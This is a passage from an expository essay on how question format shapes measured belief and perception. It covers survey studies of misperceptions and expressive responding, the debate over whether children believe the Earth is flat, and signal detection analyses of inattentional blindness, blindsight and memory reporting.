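This would be an example of reactivity, a change in someone's mental state caused by asking about it. Clifford and Sullivan calculate that a survey of 1,000 people with five such questions could create 160 new conspiracy beliefs. I think "new endorsements" would be safer than "new beliefs", because Clifford and Sullivan measured the increase with the same agree-disagree question, and a familiar claim may just be easier to agree with. The evidence that the two formats differ is also mixed, since the difference was statistically significant after one earlier exposure but not after three.

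### Asking the same people again

Someone who firmly believes a falsehood should still believe it a few weeks or months later. Graham used this expectation to test "misperceptions", which political scientists usually define as false beliefs held with confidence. His respondents chose between two answers to a factual question, rated their certainty from 50% to 100%, and answered the question again in a later survey.

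He then calculated how much probability people gave their original answer the second time. This was their new certainty if they repeated the answer, or 100% minus their new certainty if they switched. One Republican was at first 87% certain that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate. In the later survey he was 75% certain that Obama had, so he gave his original answer a probability of 25%. He had based that answer on the reasoning that releasing the certificate would have settled the controversy, not on any fact he remembered about it.

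People who claimed to be 100% certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 95% when they answered again, but those who claimed to be 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it only about 75%. Confidence in wrong answers was similarly unstable for well-known falsehoods about vaccines and Covid-19 and for errors that no politician promotes, such as the idea that electrons are larger than atoms. People who said they were certain that the planet had not warmed had, on average, no real confidence in this. Graham concludes that most confident wrong answers are "miseducated" guesses, which people infer on the spot from something else they believe.

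People can also be unsure of answers they get right. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before the pandemic, but ended up signing an increase. People who correctly said that it had not secured cuts gave this answer an average probability of only 53% in a later survey, though from their first answers alone we would have concluded that they knew.

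An average confidence of 75% in a falsehood could describe many people who each find it fairly plausible, or a population in which half are completely convinced and half are guessing blindly. The two cases imply very different numbers of misinformed people. Simpler measures of stability have the same ambiguity. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (King and Jenke, 2026) reports that about 25% of people change their answer when researchers repeat a question with two options. This could happen if half of all respondents had fixed views and the other half flipped coins, or if everyone had the same moderately strong leaning and gave their preferred answer 85% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 is about 25%). Asking the question more than twice would help to separate these cases, because people with fixed views would never switch.

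The other complication is that people may not know how to use a certainty scale. Graham gave some respondents a 60-to-90-second exercise in which they read about someone answering a question about gas prices, guessed how certain that person was, and learned which level was appropriate. This made measured misperceptions about 40% more stable, so some of the earlier instability came from people who said "100%" when they meant something like "probably". But this can't explain most of the gap between right and wrong answers, since everyone used the same scale.

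### Saying things to support one's side

People may also endorse a claim without believing it, because it flatters their party or insults the other one. Political scientists call this expressive responding. If it is common, paying people for correct answers should make supporters of different parties agree more, because answering out of loyalty rather than belief now costs them money.

In a 2015 study, John Bullock and his colleagues found that small payments for correct answers shrank the gaps between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gaps shrank by about four-fifths. The payment for "don't know" was between 1.2 and 2 times what a random guess would earn on average, so people who were convinced of their party's version should have turned it down. Many took it, which suggests they knew they didn't know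 the answer. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported the same year that payments also reduced partisan differences in reports about the economy, and so did an on-screen appeal to be accurate.

Payment could have changed the partisans' answers even if they hadn't been lying. It may make people think harder, and a person who distrusts official unemployment figures may give the official figure because she expects the researchers to pay for it. The free appeal gave people no financial reason to say what the researchers wanted to hear, so expected payment can't explain its effect, though the appeal could still have made them think harder.

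Some of the partisan gap also comes from guessing. Polls on political facts rarely offer "don't know", and people who don't know can choose an answer based on party loyalty, even if they aren't trying to show support for their party. Shen, Sood and Weitzel find in a working paper that common features of commercial poll questions inflate partisan gaps in belief by 40%, so a gap of 10 points would look like 14. This is partly because such questions lead people who don't know to answer anyway.

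Graham used money to measure how strongly people believed their answers. Respondents chose between a lottery ticket that won if their answer was correct and a ticket with a fixed chance of winning, such as 8 in 10. Someone who prefers to bet on her answer over an 8 in 10 chance, but not over a 9 in 10 chance, must think she is between 80% and 90% likely to be right. The prizes went up to $100. If people had endorsed falsehoods only to support their party, they should have abandoned them here. Instead, those who had given a wrong answer that suited their party still gave it a probability of 65%, compared with 62% when they answered again without payment in the later survey. They apparently believed their answers, though they were far from certain. Money made more difference when the truth suited someone's party, since people were then less willing to bet on it than their earlier answers implied.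 In this survey, people cheering for their party mostly overstated their knowledge of convenient truths.

Hill and Roberts still found acquiescence when they paid people for correct answers. A respondent who has no idea which answer is correct can't earn more by being sincere.

### Hiding the answer in a count

A list experiment is another way to look for insincere answers. It lets people report a belief without revealing to anyone that they hold it. The steps are as follows:

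1. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups.
2. The first group sees four ordinary statements and reports how many of them are true, without saying which.
3. The second group sees the same four statements plus the one that the researcher cares about, such as "Barack Obama is a Muslim", and also reports only a number.
4. The researcher subtracts the first group's average from the second group's. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of people count the extra statement as true.
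5. The researcher compares this with a direct question. If 40% endorse the statement directly, then about 10% of respondents may have been saying something they didn't believe.

This works because nobody can see which statements a respondent counted, so she gains little by cheering or by hiding an embarrassing view. The extra statement must not change how people judge the other four. Those four also need to mix statements that people are likely to think true with ones they are likely to think false, because a respondent who thinks all four true would reveal her belief in the fifth by answering "five".

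List experiments are very imprecise. If answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, a survey with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. A list experiment of that size could easily miss the 10-point difference in the example. Careless answers can also make it look as if people believe a statement when nobody does. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so if 10% of respondents do this, they add five points to the apparent share who believe the statement.

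In several tests published in 2018, Adam Berinsky asked Republicans whether Obama was a Muslim and Democrats whether people in the government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance. He found very little expressive responding in either case. One test was a list experiment, a method so imprecise that finding no difference is weak evidence, but his other methods, which included asking people directly not to respond expressively, also suggested that few did. Graham and Omer Yair later reached a similar conclusion about Republicans who said that fraud decided the 2020 election.

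I don't think these findings contradict the experiments from 2015. Many of the questions in those experiments were about topics such as economic trends, which people know little about, so a small incentive can change their answers. By contrast, someone who says that Obama is a Muslim may have heard it many times from people she trusts. More importantly, people can be sincere without being sure, so a person can honestly report her best guess today and a different one next month.

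### Letting people explain

Free text helps show what kind of belief lies behind an endorsement. Graham asked some respondents how they had reached an answer. One Republican had said it was false that Trump was recorded boasting about grabbing women. He explained that he wasn't sure, because the mainstream media had spread so much disinformation about Trump that he couldn't keep up. By the second survey he was 99% certain that no such recording existed. A researcher who saw only his certainty would have classified him as firmly misinformed about the tape. His explanation suggests that his firmer belief was about the media, and a correction that dealt only with the tape would not address that belief.

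Researchers are still testing how much question format affects reported belief in conspiracy theories. In *Does it matter how we measure conspiracy beliefs?*, Snagovsky and Stockemer (2025) tested this by randomly assigning 3,518 Canadians to one of three ways of introducing conspiratorial claims. An open question could leave the claim out entirely. Researchers could tell respondents that President Biden has made few public appearances, ask "Why do you think that is?", and only afterwards show them the two explanations from the choice format.

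Someone who volunteers the theory that Biden is hiding dementia can't be acquiescing and didn't learn it from the survey. But the share who volunteer it would probably be lower than the share who believe it, for the same reason that few people volunteer promotion as something they want from a job. The most informative group might be those who don't mention the theory but choose it once they see it. If they still choose it a month later, and can give a reason that doesn't just repeat the option, it would be reasonable to say they believe it.

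## Do young children believe the Earth is flat?

Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s about whether young children believe that the Earth is flat, and much of the argument is about how to ask them. When children draw the Earth and answer questions in their own words, many seem to think that it is flat or hollow, or that there are two Earths, but most pick the sphere when they choose from a set of ready-made models.

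The dispute matters for theories of where beliefs come from. The psychologist Gavin Nobes explains in *Understanding the earth* that nobody tells children the Earth is flat, so a child who believes it must have worked it out from what she sees around her. Children who know that the Earth is a ball must have learned this from other people. The dispute also matters for teaching, because a teacher would have to argue a child out of a flat-Earth theory but could simply tell a child with no theory what shape the Earth is.

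### Drawings and open questions

*Mental models of the earth* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1992) reports interviews with 60 American children. According to PsyBlog's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat*, the children were aged 6 to 11 and each answered 48 questions. They drew the Earth, the sky and the people who live there, and answered open questions, such as what shape the Earth is and where they would end up if they walked in a straight line for many days.

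The question about walking is "generative", meaning the child has to work out an answer nobody is likely to have told her. Vosniadou and Brewer wanted such questions because a child can repeat her teacher's word "round" without knowing what follows from it.

They concluded that most of the children had a mental model, a single picture of the Earth that a child can consult to answer new questions. Apart from the correct model, a sphere with people living all around it, the main ones, as Vaiopoulou and Papageorgiou describe them, are:

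- a flat Earth, shaped like a rectangle or a disc
- a dual Earth, with a round one up in the sky and a flat one where people live
- a hollow sphere, with people on flat ground inside it
- a flattened sphere, with people on the flat parts at the top and bottom

Vosniadou and Brewer see the last three as compromises. In *Mental Models of the Day Night Cycle* (1994), they propose that children interpret what they see and hear using a few basic assumptions, such as that unsupported objects fall. A girl who hears the Earth is a ball, but is sure people would slide off a ball, can resolve the conflict by deciding that people live inside it. If this is right, children's mistakes should be consistent with one another.

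To decide which model of the Earth a child had, Vosniadou and Brewer listed the answers they expected for each model and compared the child's answers with each list. For example, a child with the hollow-sphere model should say that the Earth is round, that people live inside it and that the sky is only on top. The researchers matched 49 of the 60 children (82%) to a model.

However, the matching of answers to models was generous. Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003) point out in *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community* that Vosniadou and Brewer revised their lists after looking at the children's answers, and ignored one "acceptable deviation" per child. Vosniadou and Brewer could therefore count a child as having the spherical model even if she drew people inside the circle. Some of the questions also overlapped. For example, a child who has just said the Earth has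 no edge is unlikely to then say she could fall off it.

Allowing deviations can't be the whole explanation. Vosniadou's team later stopped allowing them and still matched at least 80% of children to a model, according to Straatemeier, van der Maas and Jansen (2008), in *Children’s knowledge of the earth*.

### Choosing a plastic Earth

Nobes and colleagues replaced the drawings with three plastic models: a ball, a ball with a flat top, and a flat disc. They interviewed 167 children aged 4 to 8 in East London. Each child pointed to the model that showed how the world really is, then used it to answer three more questions with two possible answers each. (The interviewers told the children at the start that they could say they didn't know, so this was not strictly a forced choice, but nearly all of them answered every question.) The table shows how many gave the scientific answer:

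| Answer | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Age 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is like the ball | 62.7% | 91.4% | 98.3% |
| You can't fall off the edge | 68.0% | 62.1% | 70.2% |
| People can live all over it | 52.9% | 69.0% | 89.7% |
| The sky is all around it | 31.4% | 60.0% | 65.5% |

Even among the youngest children, nearly two-thirds chose the ball, compared with the one-third expected from guessing. Michael Siegal and his colleagues used similar models and questions in Australia and found that 4- and 5-year-olds often knew scientific facts about the Earth. They also found that Australian children learned its shape earlier than English children, although the two groups were about equally good at spatial reasoning. Australian children have early lessons on the subject, so the difference suggests they learn the Earth's shape from other people.

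Nobes and colleagues also tested whether each child's answers fitted together. They propose that, instead of mental models, children have separate fragments of knowledge, which become coherent only when they grasp the scientific account. If so, a child's answer to one question doesn't predict her answer to another, and we can find the expected share of children giving any combination of answers by multiplying the shares who gave each one. Among the 8-year-olds, 0.983 × 0.702 × 0.897 × 0.655, or about 41%, should get all four questions right even if none of them has a coherent picture of the Earth.

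Across all ages, 35.8% of the children gave a combination of answers that matched one of Vosniadou and Brewer's models. If children had only fragments of knowledge, 31.2% would be expected to match, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the matching children answered every question correctly. Of the 162 children in this analysis, 14 (about 9%) matched a flat, hollow or flattened Earth, compared with the roughly 10% expected from fragments alone. One child gave all four flat-Earth answers, and none used both the ball and the disc to show two Earths.

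The same calculation makes the earlier figure of 82% less impressive. In London the six most common combinations covered 77% of the children, which is also what we would expect if their knowledge were fragmented. A researcher who read the answers first and then named a model after each common combination could have reported that three-quarters of the children had coherent theories.

But guessing could hide coherent beliefs in this kind of test. Lucky guesses add correct answers and break up any pattern in a child's other answers. Nobes and colleagues reply that guessing should have made the children they tested do worse than Vosniadou and Brewer's, but they did better. This isn't convincing, because Vosniadou and Brewer used open interviews, where a child with no idea is much less likely to be right by luck.

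Some of the London figures look like guessing. The youngest children split almost evenly on whether people can live all over the world, and the 8-year-olds did hardly any better than the youngest on whether people could fall off the edge. But guessing can't explain why almost all of the 8-year-olds chose the ball, or why more than two-thirds of the youngest children put the sky only on top. Nobes and colleagues say they found no evidence that intuitions guided the children's answers. That seems too strong, because these children shared an idea about where the sky is, even if it was only what they see when they look up.

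### Changing one thing at a time

The London and American studies differed in the children's ages, the questions, the materials and the analysis, so researchers began to compare methods within a single study. Vosniadou, Skopeliti and Ikospentaki (2004), in *Modes of knowing and ways of reasoning in elementary astronomy*, tested 72 first- and third-graders at a school in Athens and gave each child either open questions or forced choices. Most of the children who got open questions gave answers that fitted a small number of models. Those who got forced choices gave more correct answers, but their answers were less consistent with each other.

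The two sides therefore largely agree about what happens when the format changes, but disagree about why. Vosniadou and colleagues think that forced choices, together with a model of a round Earth, can stop children from building a picture of their own. They also think the two methods draw on different forms of knowing, which is a claim of dissociation. Nobes thinks the naive models are an artefact of drawings and confusing questions.

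Studies usually paired forced-choice questions with solid models, and open questions with drawings. To separate the effects of question type and medium, Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee (2006), in *Children's representations of the earth*, varied both with 59 six-year-olds. Drawings and open questions each made naive models of the Earth seem more common, so some of the difference that might be attributed to open questions came from the drawing.

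Jarrett (2005), in *What on Earth…?*, notes that a child might draw a flat Earth because it's easier than drawing a sphere. Nobes and colleagues describe a study in which the same children drew the Earth and chose a plastic model two weeks apart. For most children, the drawing had little or no relation to the choice, and many whose drawings suggested a naive model chose the ball. But naive models also appear in tasks without drawing. When another team asked Indian children to shape the Earth in clay or select a model, they found flat and hollow Earths but no dual ones.

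Frède, Nobes and colleagues (2011), in *The acquisition of scientific knowledge*, interviewed 178 French children aged 5 to 11, varying the questions, the medium and the analysis. Forced choices again produced more scientific answers than open questions did. The children appeared to have naive models only when the researchers used Vosniadou and Brewer's coding scheme. When the researchers instead tested statistically whether the answers were associated with one another, they found no sign of such models.

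This comparison is especially useful because changing the analysis can't change what the children said. But a test on a whole group can miss a rare belief. If 5% of the French children believed in a hollow Earth, that would be only nine children.

Vosniadou and colleagues also object that a forced choice between a scientific answer and an intuitive one leaves out compromises between the two. A child who thinks that people live inside a hollow ball may find no answer that fits. Straatemeier and colleagues addressed this with a paper-and-pencil test whose answers included the main models that earlier researchers had reported in Western countries. They gave one version to 328 Dutch children and an improved version to another 381.

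Straatemeier and colleagues then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people who tend to give the same set of answers. If some children have a flat-Earth model, the analysis should find a group with a high probability of choosing a disc or rectangle and also of saying that people live only on top. These probabilities can be below 100%, which allows for slips, and the method can also find models that nobody expected. They found no support for the naive models. Children's answers became more consistent with age, as we would expect if fragments gradually come together.

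### What astronomers say about the Earth

Open questions have a different weakness, because children may misunderstand them. Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki gave Vosniadou and Brewer's questions to university students. Many said that the Earth is flat or that people live only on top of it, and some drew flat, hollow or dual Earths, as the children had. In interviews afterwards, all the students knew that the Earth is a sphere. Those who had given naive answers said the questions were confusing.

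Some of the students had odd ideas about the Earth, so poor knowledge might explain part of this result. In *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022) therefore tested 44 astronomers and astronomy students at observatories in Paris and Toulouse. Even when the researchers used each person's most scientific answers, they could classify only 18 of the 42 who completed the drawings as having a scientific model of the Earth under Vosniadou and Brewer's scheme.

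Many of the astronomers' "wrong" answers were reasonable. More of them described the Earth as a flattened ball than as a round one, and the Earth is slightly flattened. When asked what is below the Earth, some wondered whether the question meant the soil under their feet or the space beyond the planet.

The anthropologist Tim Ingold discusses an interview with a girl called Darcy, who had said that the Earth is round. When the experimenter used "earth" to mean the ground, Darcy agreed that it wasn't round, then insisted again that the Earth is. Vosniadou and Brewer took such answers as evidence that a child holds a dual Earth model. Ingold thinks Darcy was consistent, because she used "earth" for the planet and "ground" for what we stand on. The dual Earth seems the least secure of the naive models, since it also didn't appear when children used clay or plastic.

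Yet misunderstanding explains scattered wrong answers better than coherent ones. The astronomers who didn't qualify for the scientific model gave a mixture of answers that fitted no model, including the flat, hollow and dual Earth models. The astronomers also chose from a list of answers for most questions, so their task wasn't quite the same as a child's in an open interview.

Better evidence about children comes from rewording the questions while keeping them open. In an earlier experiment, Panagiotaki and her colleagues gave some 6- and 7-year-olds the original questions and others a clearer version. In the clearer version, children imagined that they were astronauts looking at the Earth through a spaceship window, and then said what shape it was. On four questions that the astronomers also answered, the average scores were:

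| Group | Questions | Scientific answers (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 6–7 | Original | 1.93 |
| Astronomers | Original | 2.48 |
| Children aged 6–7 | Reworded | 3.25 |

The children who heard the clearer questions did better than the astronomers. Nobody had shown them a plastic ball, so much of the apparent difference between open and closed questions may be due to how clear the questions were. However, besides removing an ambiguity, the spaceship may remind children of photographs of the Earth from space, and a child can describe a photograph without knowing why people in Australia don't fall off the Earth.

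### Recognising the right answer

Vosniadou and colleagues' strongest objection to forced-choice questions is that a child only has to recognise the scientific answer. She has probably seen a globe, and she may pick a ball as the Earth's shape because it looks familiar or because she thinks the researcher wants her to.

Children seem readier than adults to accept explanations a researcher offers. Tram and Varnhagen (1998), in *Questions in a Research Setting*, had 60 third-graders and 66 university students spell 32 invented words, such as "smag", and say how they had known the spelling. One group answered in their own words. The others heard three possible explanations but could give their own instead. Some heard plausible explanations, such as that "smag" sounded like "smog" with an "a", while others heard far-fetched ones, such as that "smag" was a game they used to play when they were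 younger.

Children and adults responded similarly to the plausible explanations. When the explanations were far-fetched, adults were clearly more likely than children to reject them and give their own. The children in this study were about as old as the oldest children in the London study, and younger children may be even more willing to accept a far-fetched explanation.

This is a good reason to distrust a child's agreement with a single suggestion, but it matters less when the child chooses between plastic models. The researcher offered both a disc and a ball, so a child who would accept anything had no reason to prefer the ball. Answers to the other London questions also give little sign that children were saying yes to please the interviewer. Among the youngest, 53% said yes when asked whether people can live all over the world, but only 32% did when asked whether they would fall off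 the edge.

It is harder to rule out that children merely recognize the right answer. Straatemeier and colleagues argue that explanations measure knowledge as indirectly as choices do, and that if mental models play an important role in children's thinking, they should appear in both. This is a fair reply to the claim that open questions are better in general. But Vosniadou and colleagues care about generative questions because a child who picks the ball and then says that people can live only on top has learned what a globe looks like without learning much about the planet.

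A wrong answer to a generative question doesn't show that a child believes in a flat Earth, either. Live Science's *No, Really* describes an experiment in which 44 people estimated distances between cities on different continents, and many answered as if the Earth were flat. They presumably knew that it is round but failed to use this knowledge, and children can fail in the same way.

Together, the comparisons make it unlikely that most 6-year-olds in the countries studied believe the Earth is flat or hold any other naive model. The evidence for such beliefs depended too much on the wording of the questions, the drawings and the method of analysis. The beliefs of 4- and 5-year-olds are less clear. In London, 20% of them chose the disc and 18% the flat-topped ball. This even split looks more like guessing than a shared belief in a flat Earth, but it comes from only 19 children. Many children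 of this age may have no settled view until someone asks.

The comparisons also don't show that children who choose the ball understand what they have chosen. *When Is an Interview an Inter View?* (Blown and Bryce, 2022) defends open interviews for this reason. Blown and Bryce argue that children partly create their ideas as they recall them, so an interviewer should assume a child has more to say and adapt the next question to the child's last answer. They accept that nobody can repeat such an interview exactly, which makes its reliability hard to check. Siegal also warned that children who are asked nearly the same question twice may decide their first answer was wrong and change it.

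Joseph Nussbaum's 1979 study suggests a way to combine the methods. He interviewed 240 Israeli children aged 10 to 14, who first drew the Earth, then chose between drawings he supplied and explained their choices. Suppose a younger child draws a flat Earth but chooses a drawing of a ball. If she explains that people on the far side don't fall because things fall towards the middle of the Earth, her own drawing was misleading. If she says that nobody lives there because they would fall off, she has recognised the right shape but still thinks about falling as if the ground were flat.

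## Why do people choose correctly about what they say they did not notice?

Adults, like the children who drew a flat Earth and then chose a ball, can pick a right answer that they did not give unprompted, even about something that happened in front of them a moment earlier. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted basketball passes while someone in a gorilla suit, or carrying an umbrella, walked through the game. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that 46% missed the intruder. Psychologists call this failure to notice inattentional blindness and usually measure it by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual.

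Someone who says "no" may have seen nothing, or may have had a faint impression of something and decided it wasn't worth mentioning. To tell these cases apart, psychologists use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide from uncertain evidence.

### Sensitivity and caution

Suppose a display flashes for a fifth of a second, and a woman has to say whether there was a line near its edge. Signal detection theory treats the visual information she receives as a single amount of evidence. Because vision is noisy, this amount varies between flashes, even when there is no line. A line raises the average, but some blank displays still produce more evidence than some displays with a line. She therefore needs a response criterion, an amount of evidence above which she says "yes".

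Researchers can't observe the evidence or the criterion, but they can work out both from two rates. H is how often she says "yes" when the line was there, and F is how often she says "yes" when it wasn't. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d' (pronounced "d prime"), measures sensitivity as the distance between the average evidence with a line and the average without one, so it is 0 for someone who can't tell the difference. The second, c, is the distance of her criterion from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means she is reluctant to say "yes".

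Suppose she says "yes" to 31% of the displays with a line and 7% of those without. The 7% rate means her criterion lies 1.48 standard deviations above the average for blank displays, and the 31% rate means it lies 0.50 above the average for displays with a line. The two averages are therefore 0.98 apart, which is d'. Their midpoint is 0.49 above the blank average, so c is 1.48 − 0.49, or 0.99.

She denies seeing the line 69% of the time when it is there. If there is always a line and she only has to say whether it was on the left or the right, she doesn't need a criterion, because she can compare the evidence from the two sides and choose the stronger. The difference between the two noisy amounts is √2 times as variable as either one, so with a d' of 0.98 it favours the correct side about 76% of the time.

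The next table shows what other people with the same eyesight would say if they differed only in caution:

| Criterion | Says "yes" when the line is there | Says "yes" when it isn't | Correct on left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (c = 0.99) | 31% | 7% | 76% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| Lenient (c = −0.99) | 93% | 69% | 76% |

A researcher who asked only the yes-or-no question, and only when there was a line, might conclude that the lenient person sees three times as well as the cautious one.

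The 76% is an average over all displays, including those on which the cautious woman said "yes". When she says "no", her impression is usually weaker. If the same impression determines both her answers, she will still choose the correct side about two-thirds of the times she has just denied seeing anything. This account differs from the standard correction for guessing, which assumes that people either know an answer or know nothing about it.

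This kind of caution isn't necessarily a mistake. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal c is the natural logarithm of the odds against a line, divided by d'. The cautious woman's criterion would be ideal if she expected a line on about 28% of the displays.

### Denying that anything was there

In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues applied this theory in five online experiments with about 25,000 people. Each person could give only one useful answer, because after that they would expect the event. The researchers pooled the answers and analysed them as if they came from a single person.

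In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side for 200 milliseconds. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 (28.6%) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them that there had been a vertical red line on the left or the right and asked them to say which, guessing if necessary. Of those who said they had noticed nothing, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

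The later experiments varied the object and the question. In two of them, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a box while an extra shape crossed the screen for five seconds.

| Unexpected object | Said they noticed nothing | Sensitivity (d') among those people |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | 28.6% | Side: 0.51 |
| Red or blue line | 27.7% | Colour: 0.38 |
| Black or white shape | 57.3% | Colour: 0.82; shape: 0.21; side: no clear sensitivity |
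| Orange or green shape | 29% | Colour: 0.12; shape: 0.23; side: no clear sensitivity |

The 0.82 probably overstates people's sensitivity to colour. People who were counting black squares were much more likely to notice a black shape than a white one, so those who noticed nothing could have inferred that the shape was white. The experiment with orange and green shapes removed this clue, and sensitivity to colour fell to 0.12. At that level, someone with no preference for either colour would be right about 52% of the time, so most of these people knew very little about the shape.

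The question about colour also shows that a forced choice can have its own bias. When there had been no line, 78% of people guessed blue. If the researchers had used only blue lines, people who had seen nothing would have seemed very good at identifying them. Comparing answers about blue lines with answers about red ones removes this bias.

To measure caution, Nartker and colleagues also asked people whose display had nothing unusual in it whether they had noticed anything unusual. In the experiment with orange and green shapes, 7% of them said they had, compared with 71% of those shown an extra shape. This gives a d' of 2.01 and a c of 0.45. In the other two experiments where the researchers could measure c, it was 0.31 and 0.85. People may have doubted what they saw, or whether it counted as unusual. They may also have worried that noticing it would suggest they had neglected the counting.

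But these criteria are cautious only compared with the midpoint. By the formula for the ideal criterion, they would suit people who thought the chance that something unusual had appeared was between about a quarter and a third. That seems a reasonable expectation after two or three ordinary trials, so people may have been answering sensibly.

People could score 64% correct because everyone who said "no" had weak evidence, or because about 27% of them saw the line properly while the others guessed. Nartker and colleagues investigated this by repeating the first experiment with 5,296 people and asking how confident they were. Among those who said "no", the more confident people did worse on the left-or-right question, as we would expect if evidence comes in degrees. Yet even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance, with a d' of 0.34.

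The result for these 204 people is less secure than the others. A d' of 0.34 means about 60% correct, which is what we would get if 39 of them had seen the line and the rest were guessing. Those 39 would be less than 1% of everyone in the experiment, and a few careless people among thousands online could account for them. People had to click a separate button to submit each answer, which should have prevented accidental clicks but not inattention. Carelessness is a much less plausible explanation of the first experiment, where about 8% of the whole sample would have had to deny seeing a line that they had clearly seen.

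The results are good evidence that people can perceive something of the line and still answer "no". It is harder to say whether they were conscious of it. They might have seen it dimly, or seen it and forgotten most of it before they were asked. Or their brains might have registered its position without any conscious experience. Nartker and colleagues tentatively favour dim awareness, because they think we should treat a deliberate judgement about an object as a sign of conscious perception unless there is a good reason not to.

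### Is blindsight unconscious?

The same disagreement arises about people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the brain's outer layer to receive signals from the eyes. Some of them say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when someone makes them guess, they can often tell where an object there is, or what it is. This ability is called blindsight, and many scientists regard it as the clearest example of vision without consciousness.

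Phillips (2020), a philosopher who also worked on the experiments with Nartker, argues that blindsight may be a degraded and unusual kind of conscious vision that patients are too cautious to report. Someone who can tell two things apart but denies seeing them may have seen them consciously and set a high standard for saying so. In the published debate between Phillips and Block, this is called "the problem of the criterion". Phillips argues in *Consciousness and criterion* that it affects every study of this kind that relies on patients' reports, including studies of neglect, in which people with brain damage ignore one side of space.

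Signal detection theory shows that caution alone could produce a large gap between what people choose and what they say they saw. Suppose a patient has a d' of 2 in the affected area but says "yes" on only 5% of the trials with an object. Asked to choose which of two positions held the object, she would be correct about 92% of the time. The calculation produces this apparent split between vision and awareness while assuming only one kind of evidence and one criterion.

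However, the patient's criterion, c, would have to be extraordinarily high, at about 2.6. That would be ideal only for someone who thought the odds against an object being present were about 200 to 1. People in the experiments on inattentional blindness were far less cautious. Phillips suggests that a patient might be this cautious because her experiences no longer resemble ordinary sight and she may not want to describe them as seeing. *Visual experience and blindsight*, a review of methods, points out that the many remarks in the literature about what patients still experience often contradict each other.

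Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that Phillips can explain some of the studies but has difficulty with several important findings taken together. They accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that awareness can be clearly worse than the patient's ability to discriminate would suggest. They also deny that a change in the criterion always affects only what people are willing to say. Part of the criterion might be inside perception, so that evidence below a certain level never produces an experience. If so, a patient with a high criterion really is unaware of the object, and her "no" is accurate.

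This last possibility is the main obstacle to settling the matter with yes-or-no answers, because H and F would be the same whether a patient was withholding a faint experience or had none. The starting assumption therefore matters a lot. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that we should assume perception is conscious until someone shows otherwise. The philosophers Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos had argued that unconscious perception is already the accepted view in psychology and in everyday thinking. Under either assumption, we still need better evidence about what patients experience.

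### Being free to say nothing

People also decide how much evidence they need before they report a memory. A witness who isn't sure of a name can give it or say she doesn't remember. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, use this decision to explain an apparent conflict between two research traditions. Specialists in eyewitness testimony recommend letting witnesses tell their story freely first, and trusting this account more than their answers to specific questions. But in laboratory experiments, people usually remember more when they can choose from options than when they have to recall the answer.

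Part of the explanation is that the two traditions measure different things. Quantity is the share of what there was to remember that a person reports correctly. Accuracy is the share of what she reports that is correct. If five people were at a meeting and a witness correctly names three of them, her quantity is 60% and her accuracy is 100%. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her quantity stays at 60% but her accuracy falls to 75%.

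The usual tests also differ in two ways at once. In free recall, people produce their own answers and can leave out whatever they aren't sure of. In forced-choice recognition, they choose from given options and must answer every item. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) separated these features in three experiments by adding a recall test on which people had to answer everything and a recognition test on which they could skip items.

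People gave more correct answers when they had options to choose from. But when they could skip items, accuracy was almost identical whether they chose their answers (recognition) or produced them (recall). Being free to skip improved accuracy by 61% to 89% on the recall tests and by 15% to 38% on the recognition tests. The gains were probably smaller for recognition because options allow more lucky guesses. Free recall's supposed advantage in accuracy therefore came from letting people skip items.

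Suggestive questions are still risky for witnesses. The three experiments took place in a laboratory, and a witness who hears a false but plausible detail from a police officer may later remember seeing it.

When people withhold more answers, they usually gain accuracy and lose quantity. Suppose a witness faces ten questions and has a possible answer to each. Four of these answers have a 95% chance of being right, three have a 60% chance and three have a 20% chance:

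| What she reports | Answers given | Expected to be correct | Quantity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten answers | 10 | 6.2 | 62% | 62% |
| Answers she thinks more likely right than wrong | 7 | 5.6 | 56% | 80% |
| Only answers she is almost sure of | 4 | 3.8 | 38% | 95% |

A person who withholds her three worst answers loses few correct ones, since most of those three were wrong. If she is stricter and withholds three more, she loses about two correct answers.

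Koriat and Goldsmith found that people withhold more answers when mistakes are penalized more heavily. In one condition, participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. In another, a single wrong answer lost them everything they had won. Under the harsher rule, people gave fewer correct answers but were more accurate, and a quarter of them made no mistakes. Researchers who paid people to remember more have generally found that the payment made no difference. Participants could apparently choose what to report much more easily than they could improve their memory.

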